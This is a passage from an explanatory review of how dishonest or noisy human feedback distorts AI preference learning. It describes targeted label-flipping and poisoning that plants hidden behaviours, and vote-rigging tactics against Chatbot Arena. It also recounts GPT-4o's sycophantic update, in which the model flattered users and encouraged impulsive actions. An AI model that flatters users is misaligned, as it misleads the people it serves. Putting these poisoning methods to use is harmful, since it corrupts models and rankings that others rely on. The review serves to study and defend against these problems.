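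Reports disagree about how much damage random errors do. *Aligning to Illusions* cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which reward models seemed robust until 30 to 40% of labels were flipped. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2024 study, by Gao and colleagues, in which 10 percentage points more noise could lower a chatbot's win rate by tens of points. The first finding concerns the reward model and the second the trained chatbot, which may help explain the disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that training a chatbot amplifies the reward model's errors, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

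### Targeted false labels

A liar can do more damage by choosing which labels to falsify. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped 30% of labels in two ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest gaps between the two answers (clear cases) or those with the smallest (close cases). Swapping clear cases left the reward model largely intact, but swapping close cases nearly destroyed what it had learned. In the smaller model, swapping close cases reversed 40% of preferences on the test pairs, compared with 23% for clear cases. Swapping *half* of all labels at random reversed 44%.

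This supports the earlier calculation that close questions are the easiest to reverse, and these are the questions that golden questions don't check.

Much smaller shares of false data can change one particular aspect of a chatbot's behaviour. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which falsely labelling 0.5% of the preference data planted a harmful hidden behaviour in chatbots trained with DPO. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests in which the effect of false data grew log-linearly with its share, so even small shares had a disproportionate effect.

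These figures are consistent with the much larger ones for random swaps because the two sets measure different outcomes. A chatbot can learn one bad habit from a few consistent examples while its average quality hardly changes. When labels are swapped at random, the false ones mostly cancel each other out.

Theoretical results also depend on what the attacker can do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts two of them. Nika and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a dataset may need many of them to mislead RLHF. Yang and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker who can flip existing labels may need to flip only a small, carefully chosen subset to steer the chatbot towards the behaviour they want. The paper adds that most defences for training on a fixed dataset were designed for random noise, not deliberate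 flips.

*When Human Preferences Flip* lets the chance of a false label depend on the content, rather than treating false labels as random noise. It trains a neural network to estimate how likely each label is to be flipped, whether through distraction or malice. In principle, this could detect that labels about one topic are less reliable than the rest.

### Reliability estimates for language models

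RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, estimates whether each label is correct while it trains a chatbot. Let $\eta$ be a rater's estimated reliability and $p$ the probability that the current chatbot's implied preferences give to the rater's choice. The method repeats three steps:

1. For each label, it calculates the probability that the label is correct,
$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$
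2. It trains the chatbot towards the rater's choice with weight $w$ and towards the opposite choice with weight $1-w$.
3. It moves the rater's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels.

Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.9. If the model gives their choice a probability of 20%, $w$ is 0.69 and the label still pushes training towards that choice, though less than before. If the model gives it 5%, $w$ is 0.32 and the label mostly pushes training away from it.

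Cao and colleagues tested their method with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers. Combined with DPO, the method raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 28.5% to 35.5% for the chatbot Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The data for these tests didn't identify individual raters, so the method treated all labels as coming from one person. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human raters, the win rates rose from 28.8% to 31.8% and from 36.7% to 41.1%. With two other training methods, treating every label as slightly uncertain did better than their method on one of the chatbots.

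They also varied the reliability that the learner assumes at the start:

| Starting reliability | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.90 | 35.5% | 33.0% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary DPO, no estimate | 28.5% | 28.6% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that 0.90 is the best starting value, and suggest that higher values make the learner trust false labels too much early on, while lower ones slow learning. The formula is consistent with their explanation for higher values, since at 0.99 training pushes against a label only once the model gives it a probability below 1%. But the unadjusted win rates differ by less than two points, so the evidence for any particular starting value is weak. Estimating reliability helped with every starting value they tried.

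In TriTrust-PBRL, the learner judges raters by a standard set by their early agreement. In RE-PO, the chatbot's existing preferences set that standard before training on any labels, because $p$ comes from those preferences. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO may trust false labels if the starting chatbot is badly wrong. They didn't observe this failure in their tests, which started from well-trained chatbots.

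*RLTHF* (2025) relies even more directly on a model, reversing every human label that conflicted with its reward model's prediction. These were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of text summaries. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels had higher win rates than those trained on the originals, and the paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

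But a higher win rate doesn't show that the people who gave those labels were wrong. Cao and colleagues added artificial errors to a dataset and found that their reliability estimates closely followed the true values, but they defined true reliability as agreement with GPT-4o, another language model. On MultiPref, their method gave most of the 227 raters high weight and a minority much less. Those in the minority may have been careless or dishonest, or they may have wanted something that GPT-4o didn't predict.

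## Experiments with people who know that a system is learning from them

The simulated liars in the last section followed rules that researchers wrote. Experiments with real people can show whether anyone behaves this way, and how skilfully. Dishonesty can change the feedback people give, what the learner infers from it and how good the final result is, but a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the next.

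### Adjusting to what the algorithm watches

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on whether listeners adapt to a recommendation algorithm. The researchers built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

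Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player chose every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

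| What participants believed | Compared with | Change in songs liked or disliked |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm mainly watches likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 |
| The algorithm mainly watches listening time | No information | −3.0 |
| They will get personal recommendations | The study is about general tastes | +3.6 |

People in the likes group marked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. People who expected recommendations also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for about a fifth less time. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more to learn from.

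Cen and colleagues measured only reports and didn't infer anyone's preferences. But all the groups heard songs from the same random pool, so a learner that treated listening time as enjoyment would wrongly conclude that people who expected recommendations liked the music less. A platform that tests a new algorithm has the same problem, because extra likes could mean that people enjoy the songs more or that they are trying harder to change what comes next.

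Extra likes can be honest. Someone who enjoys 12 songs and usually marks six of them gives the learner better information by marking all 12. The evidence of misreports comes from a survey after the experiment, which asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs up to hear similar bands, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others said they avoid liking songs they enjoy because they don't want too many similar ones.

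About 47% of the answers described clear attempts to steer an algorithm outside the study. This figure is rough. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across those runs. People may also adjust their behaviour without noticing, since participants who said they hadn't changed theirs between sessions still responded to the information about likes and listening time.

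### How skilfully people steer

The participants used obvious buttons well, but the evidence that they did anything subtler is weak. To steer an algorithm that learns from listening time, people would stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which would widen the spread of their listening times. In the listening-time group, the spread rose only slightly, and the rise wasn't statistically significant once Cen and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. People who expected recommendations mostly pressed more buttons, whatever they had been told about how the algorithm worked.

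That last result doesn't fit well with the theory that people adjust their signals out of self-interest. If they do, information about the algorithm should matter more to those who will receive its recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this and called the result surprising. Habits from other music services could explain it, but people may also use whichever button the researchers mention. Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain everything, since people in the listening-time group used fewer likes although their instructions never mentioned likes.

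Experience or interest may also affect how people respond. The prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week, but only 1.5 among less frequent users. Age made less difference than Cen and colleagues had expected. Both younger and older participants responded, though the younger ones relied more on quick skips.

The experiment can't show whether this steering would have worked, because the songs didn't depend on what participants did. Someone who clicks "like" on a disappointing Blink-182 song to get more rock music may just get more Blink-182. Participants also had little at stake, since they stood to gain a few song recommendations and nobody benefited from making the system worse for others. The researchers told them what the algorithm tracked, which users of a real service usually have to guess. The calculated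 lies in earlier sections, such as the exact exaggeration that gets Ben his curry, require much more knowledge than that.

### When people exaggerate in order to teach

The thumbs up misstated the person's opinion of the hated song, but they meant it to help the algorithm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask how a learner should interpret people who may be teaching it. A *literal* learner assumes that people make ordinary, noisy choices, while a *pedagogic* learner assumes that they choose their actions to be informative.

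In one example, a robot may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

Suppose each robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees somebody take the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability to one third, while the pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. A third kind of person, who wants to keep robots off the lawn, takes the pavement whatever the rule is. The table gives the average squared error of each robot's probability.

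| Person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 0.056 | 0 |
| Doesn't teach | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Always takes the pavement | 0.278 | 0.500 |

For the first two rows, Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The argument takes three steps:

1. With a teacher, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because its behaviour is the best response to teaching.
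2. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher has changed her behaviour to help that robot.
3. With someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its behaviour is the best response to that person.

From best to worst, the values for the four combinations are therefore 0, 0.056, 0.167 and 0.250. A robot that wrongly assumes literal behaviour comes second, and one that wrongly assumes teaching comes last. Assuming literal behaviour is therefore safer when the designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet.

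Milli and Dragan reanalysed demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants in 2016. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, and reaching the goal earned 10. Each point was worth two cents. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group heard that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that they would earn this learner's points as well. People in the teaching group were more likely to walk over several safe colours and to loop back over safe tiles, which made their routes more informative.

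This study directly measured the accuracy of the inferred goals, as the share of cases in which the robot identified the right combination of safe and dangerous colours. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't significant.

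One reason is that not everyone teaches the way the model assumes. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so the real participants must also have differed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

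A more accurate model of people might not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. Their example also works with lunches. Suppose three people with goal A order two pizzas and a soup, and six people with goal B order two soups and four salads. Two models both describe the A group correctly. For people with goal B, the first model correctly gives a one-third chance of soup and a two-thirds chance of salad, while the second reverses these proportions. The first model predicts the nine orders better, giving them four times the probability that the second does.

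But pizza always reveals goal A and salad always reveals goal B, so only the three soups leave any doubt. If both goals start out equally likely, the first model gives B a probability of one half after a soup, while the second gives it two thirds. Two of the three soups came from people with goal B, so the second model infers the goals better. Its mistake happens to offset the wrong assumption that the goals are equally common. A developer who picks a model of dishonest raters because it predicts their ratings well could therefore end up with worse estimates of what people want.

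The proof covers hostile lying only in part, because its second step relies on the person changing their behaviour to help the robot. A liar changes it for other reasons, so the ranking may not hold. In the grass example, the literal robot still does better with the person who always takes the pavement, because it draws a weaker conclusion from what it sees. But it would have a lower error, 0.250, if it ignored that person. A literal reading protects a learner from reading too much into well-meant signals, but it doesn't defend against someone who sets out to exploit it. The study included nobody like that, since neither group earned anything by misleading the learner.

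### When the other side can answer back

In online markets, people do have a reason to hide what they think. Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in every eBay trade could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site showed each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 trades from 2006 and 2007 to see how the first rating affected the second.

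About 70% of buyers and sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both sides would have left one in 49% of trades, but both did in 64%. Sellers were especially responsive, leaving a rating 87% of the time when the buyer already had and 51% of the time otherwise.

The content of the ratings also depended on who rated first. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. A bad trade can leave both sides unhappy, which would explain some correlation, but not why it depends so much on the order.

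Bolton and colleagues' counts suggest that complaining first was risky for buyers. When both sides rated a trade and the buyer gave a problematic rating first, the seller's rating was also problematic at least 81% of the time, compared with at most 25% when the buyer gave a problematic rating after the seller had rated. ("Problematic" includes neutral ratings and ratings that the traders later withdrew.) Sellers who responded to a negative rating with one of their own typically did so in less than a day.

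This is more skilful than anything in the music experiment, but it needs no knowledge of statistics, because a seller only has to wait for the buyer's rating and answer a negative one with another. Buyers who see this in a seller's history may keep their complaints to themselves, which makes the seller look better to everyone else. Retaliation could also help a seller remove a complaint, because eBay let traders withdraw ratings by mutual agreement, and a buyer with a negative rating had more reason to agree. Withdrawal rules are meant to help people settle disputes, but *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) argues from a later laboratory experiment that common versions encourage strategic ratings.

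The eBay records show only what traders reported, not how good each trade was. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels therefore used laboratory markets to compare two ways of making retaliation harder. One hid both ratings so that neither side could react to the other's. The other kept the old ratings but let buyers add ratings of the seller that the seller couldn't answer. They report that these changes to the feedback system led to more accurate information, more trust and more efficient trade. eBay adopted the second design. But a laboratory market can't reproduce the years of ratings on which a real seller's income may depend, and sellers with that much to lose may look harder for ways around a new rule.

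Airbnb, which lets people rent homes to travellers, tested the first approach on its real users. In the control group, guests and hosts could read the other side's review before writing their own. In the treatment group, the site hid both reviews until each side had written one or a time limit had passed. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, report these effects of hiding the reviews:

| Measure | Change |
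|---|---|
| Guests' reviews with negative text | +12% |
| Hosts' reviews with negative text | +17% |
| One-star ratings from guests | −31% |
| Guests' average rating | −0.25% |

These are relative changes, so a 12% rise means about 112 negative reviews for every 100 before. The first two rows suggest that people became more willing to criticise once the other side couldn't punish them. The third suggests that guests had been giving some one-star ratings in revenge. The two kinds of dishonesty had pulled the average in opposite directions, which helps explain why it barely moved and why a platform that watched only the average would have missed most of the change.

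Hiding the reviews made them more honest by removing a reason to lie, without the site having to work out which reviews were false. The change also brought in more reviews, apparently because people were curious to see what the other side had written.

In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found that hiding reviews reduced retaliation and lowered ratings, but the better reports did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor listings win business because guests can't tell them from good ones. The small size of the effect may be part of the reason, since a fall of 0.25% is about a hundredth of a star for a host who averages 4.8.

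Bad experiences can also go unreported. According to Holtz and Fradkin, guests reviewed their hosts after 69% of stays. When Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had gone many days without writing a review, the review rate rose by 70% and the share of five-star reviews fell by eight percentage points. A learner that treats the missing reviews as similar to the ones it has will overestimate how satisfied people are, even if every review is honest.

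Here too, more accurate feedback didn't improve the outcome. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) studied coupons for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average, but they didn't change how many nights the listings sold or improve measures of the quality of later stays.

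## Dishonest feedback recorded in systems in use

Airbnb could compare hidden reviews with visible ones because it ran both at once. Most working systems have no such comparison, so the evidence about them comes from dismissals, confessions, companies' own accounts of what went wrong, and ratings that drift over the years.

### Contractors who let a chatbot do the rating

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that firms had dismissed contractors for using AI to do work they were paid to do themselves. Their job was to improve OpenAI's models, partly by rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that some projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that people use AI and lose their jobs for it all the time.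 Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them, but it gave no figures. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

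A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sabotage, either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

That doubt is reasonable if there's only one such person. Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, and the saboteur clicks at random on half the questions and picks the answer they think is worse on the other half. If the saboteur judges answers as well as the honest raters do, they pick the better one 35% of the time. One such rater among 300 lowers the better answer's share of the votes only from 80% to 79.85%. If a fifth of the raters did the same, the share would fall to 71%, and the learner would infer a reward gap about a third smaller. The interview isn't enough to tell which case is closer to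 the truth.

Workers who submit a chatbot's ratings as their own do a different kind of damage. They are misreporting, though the chatbot's choice may still be sensible, and perhaps better than a tired person's. But if ten raters paste the same two answers into the same chatbot, their ratings are hardly more independent than those of one person with ten accounts, even if the raters never coordinated. Any bias the chatbot has, such as towards long answers, then affects all ten.

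In mid-2026 New Scientist quoted three more workers under false names, according to HuffPost Greece. "Alice" said that every company she had worked for clearly banned using AI and tried to enforce the ban, but she didn't think they could stop it. She blamed low pay and projects that end without warning. "Bob" used AI in his own training work and was then promoted to a job that involved catching others who did. "Carol" first had a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income, and ended up passing everything through it. None of the three described wanting to steer a model or make it worse.

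This evidence is thin. It comes from seven workers, all anonymous or under false names, whom journalists found because they had something to tell. Their accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

The only measured rate comes from an older study of a different task. Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI* describes how researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology hired 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise 16 extracts from medical papers. The researchers checked the summaries for signs of ChatGPT using a detection model they had trained themselves. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* reports their estimate that ChatGPT was used for 33% to 46% of the work. Writing a summary takes much longer than choosing between two answers, so these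 workers had more reason to give the task to ChatGPT. The estimate also depends on the detector's accuracy.

Poor working conditions can also produce bad ratings from people who mean well. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. So a developer who finds careless ratings can't assume the raters were cheating.

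Cox and New Scientist's workers give no measure of how the false ratings changed a reward model. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham comes closest to an assessment, in a comment in the New Scientist report. Models can degrade badly when they train on AI-written material, but he thinks this probably isn't happening in practice, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. His comment is about models losing their abilities, and a model could avoid that but still learn a distorted picture of what people prefer.

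### Why dismissals don't give a rate

The documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers, who check other contractors' work, that AI detectors are unreliable and should not be used. They tell reviewers to look instead for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue," the instructions say. They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because contractors who know the signs can hide them.

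Most of these signs appear in written work. A worker who uses a chatbot only to choose between the left and right answers leaves no text to check for signs such as dashes. Speed is almost the only sign left, and the worker can hide it by waiting before clicking. "Alice" said that only the sloppiest workers get caught, since anyone who knows the usual signs can tell the chatbot to avoid them.

The number of dismissals therefore depends as much on how well reviewers detect cheating as on how many raters cheat. Suppose a firm dismisses about 5% of its raters for using AI. Each row below would produce that figure.

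| Raters who cheat | Cheats the firm catches | Honest raters it dismisses by mistake | Cheats among those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | None | 0% |
| 50% | One in ten | None | 47% |
| 1% | All | 4% | 0% |

In the second row, the firm may believe it has cleaned up its data when nearly half of the remaining raters are cheating. If the cheaters click at random, a true preference of 80% shows up as 66%, and the inferred reward gap is less than half its true size. In the third row, most of the people the firm removed were honest raters whose style looked suspicious.

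The dishonest raters a firm catches were careless or unlucky, so they differ from the ones it misses. A developer who used the caught cases to model dishonest raters would end up modeling clumsy ones. Questions with known answers would give an estimate of dishonesty that doesn't depend on writing style, but a rater who lies only on close questions would still pass them, and a chatbot might too.

### Votes on public leaderboards

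On public leaderboards, people can have a stronger motive for dishonest feedback than saving time. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a question, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their scores. A high rank is good publicity, so a developer could gain from false votes.

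*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many it would take. Its simulation replayed past votes and added an attacker who could recognise the target model 95% of the time. The results for models near the top were:

| Change in rank | False votes | Share of the votes the model already had | Questions the attacker had to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
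| 4th to 5th | 163 | 0.8% | 10,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 0.7% | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because the site chooses the models, and the attacker voted only when the target seemed to be one of them. Limiting how often one person can use the site is therefore an effective defence against this attacker.

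Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker trying to raise one model's rank can do much better by also voting on pairs that don't include that model. The colleague in an earlier section used the same tactic, lying about soup and curry to get salad chosen. The researchers added votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, a small model rose 15 places with rigged votes, but only one place when about 27,000 new votes followed the normal pattern.

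Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. With false votes equal to up to 10% of the data, they could raise some models by as many as 20 places. Raising a model two or three places often took false votes equal to less than 2% of the data. They found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the main leaderboard, for text, which has over five million votes, should be harder to manipulate than the smaller ones for code and search.

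These percentages are much higher than the ones Min and colleagues found, but dataset size is only one factor. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model is easier to raise if many others score just above it. Its rank can then change a lot while its score barely moves. On the leaderboard's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 7 points means that people prefer the better model 51% of the time. By the earlier formula for one-sided liars, voters who always back the weaker model can reverse a gap of up to 7 points if they make up 2% of the voters on a pair, and up to 39 points if they make up 10%. False votes of this kind can change the order of two nearly equal models, but can't make a poor model look excellent.

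The top of a model ranking can be fragile even if nobody lies. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would most change the result. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing the two most influential votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. Removing two at random would almost never do this. MT-bench, a set of comparisons with expert judges and carefully written questions, was notably more robust. RLHF reward models rarely depend on which of two near-equal options comes first, so the fragility of the top rank doesn't directly apply to them.

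An attacker can distort a ranking even with honest votes. If a model is especially good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask all their questions in Hungarian and truthfully vote for the better answer each time. Fleisig and colleagues found that choosing questions this way raised some models by up to 15 places, and that as few as 500 questions were enough to change ranks. Auditing individual votes would not reveal the attack, because each vote is honest and only the mix of questions misrepresents what people want answered. Counting each language or topic equally would limit the damage, but an attacker could choose a category that is harder to spot.

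Combining chosen questions with extra entries raised one model by 45 places. The extra entries were copies of models that the target tended to beat and its competitors tended to lose to. To limit such gains, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this change, the largest gain from extra entries alone fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

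The idea comes from elections in two Pacific countries, Kiribati and Nauru, which also provide some evidence that people use such tactics. Kiribati has used the Borda count, the rule that preference learning implicitly follows, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research documenting tactical voting and tactical nominations there. Nauru gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. People there use the same tactics, but apparently with much less success.

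No comparable record exists for the leaderboard. All these results come from simulations, and the researchers deliberately avoided altering the live rankings. In a note to the 2025 paper on adversarial manipulation, Chatbot Arena's operators stated that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. They already limited how often people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users, and they were adding logins and tests to confirm that voters were human. These measures make false votes harder to cast, but they don't show whether a real person is voting honestly.

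In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the operator, Arena, invites anyone to audit the ranking using its open code and the part of the data it releases. Arena lists a new model once the model's score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. This minimum leaves some room for manipulation. If a model has won half of its first 1,000 comparisons against opponents of average strength, 100 false wins raise its score by about 32 points. After 50,000 comparisons, the same 100 would add less than 1 point.

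A public audit can reveal odd patterns, such as an account whose every vote helps the same model, but a fan who honestly likes that model's style may vote the same way. Fleisig and colleagues note that manipulation is hard to detect if a group spreads it out or if someone falsifies only some of their votes. Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers behind the vote-dropping study, makes the same point about mistakes. "We can never know what was in the user's mind at that time," she says in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The operators' statement could therefore be true whether there were no false votes or many that nobody noticed.

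The operator has also faced complaints that large developers could test several versions of a model privately before release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes parts of that criticism and explains that the site shows the best models more often to improve the user experience. Choosing the best of several noisy scores overstates the winner's quality even when no votes are false. Among ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average. Arena's policy is to mark such a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release.

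### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

One of the update's several changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

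Nobody has shown that these ratings were dishonest. Someone who gives a thumbs up to a flattering answer may well have enjoyed it. The case matters here because a developer increased the influence of a source of feedback that was consistently biased, and a consistent bias caused by lying would have the same effect.

A small example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the ratings have a weight of $w$, the frank answer leads by

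$$1-1.5w.$$

At a weight of 0.5 the frank answer leads by 0.25, and at 0.8 it trails by 0.2. A chatbot trained on the combined score switches from frankness to flattery when the weight passes two thirds, even though neither signal has changed and nobody has altered their ratings. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The live comparison was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on users' immediate approval, as did the new reward signal, so both would favour flattery if users approved of it. The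 expert testers were a more independent source, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight.

OpenAI's account describes a change in the model's behaviour, which the contractor reports and the leaderboard studies do not. But it doesn't separate the effect of users' ratings from that of the other changes, or compare the reward the model learned with what users would have wanted on reflection. It also can't rule out dishonest ratings, since a false thumbs up looks the same as a sincere one.

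### When an honest low rating hurts someone

A feedback channel can lose most of its information without anyone planning it. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied an online labour market where employers rate the freelancers they hire. Average public ratings rose substantially over the years, but private ratings, which freelancers couldn't see, didn't rise along with them, so better freelancers can explain at most some of the increase.

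Filippas and colleagues argue that employers don't want to harm the person they are rating. If most people get five stars, a freelancer can lose work over a four-star rating, so an employer who was only moderately satisfied gives five as well. This raises the average further, which makes four stars even more harmful. When the market began to publish summaries of the private ratings, the private ratings started to rise too. Sympathy, or a wish to avoid an awkward conversation, is enough to cause this, even without the retaliation that drove dishonest ratings on eBay.

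The private ratings make this one of the few field records in which researchers can see a gap between what people say in public and in private. Employers may be too kind in private as well, so the private ratings aren't ground truth, and the comparison may understate the inflation.

Filippas and colleagues studied the ratings but didn't measure what a learner would infer from them. The lunch case shows what to expect. Suppose a caterer is at first equally likely to be good or poor, and staff become reluctant to give fewer than five stars.

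| | Before inflation | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good caterer gets five stars | 90% | 98% |
| Chance that a poor caterer gets five stars | 30% | 85% |
| Odds for "good" after one five-star rating | 3 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| Five-star ratings in a row needed for odds of 9 to 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Odds for "poor" after one lower rating | 7 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |

A low rating is still as informative as it was, since people now give one only when they feel strongly, but there are far fewer low ratings. Most ratings are now five stars, and the assistant learns almost nothing from them if it knows about the inflation.

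An assistant that keeps using the old percentages does much worse. Before the inflation, a rating of a poor caterer moved the assistant's log-odds by an average of 1.03 towards "poor", but now it moves them by an average of 0.64 towards "good". The assistant therefore becomes more and more certain that the poor caterer is good, even though its trust in the ratings was correct when it was set.
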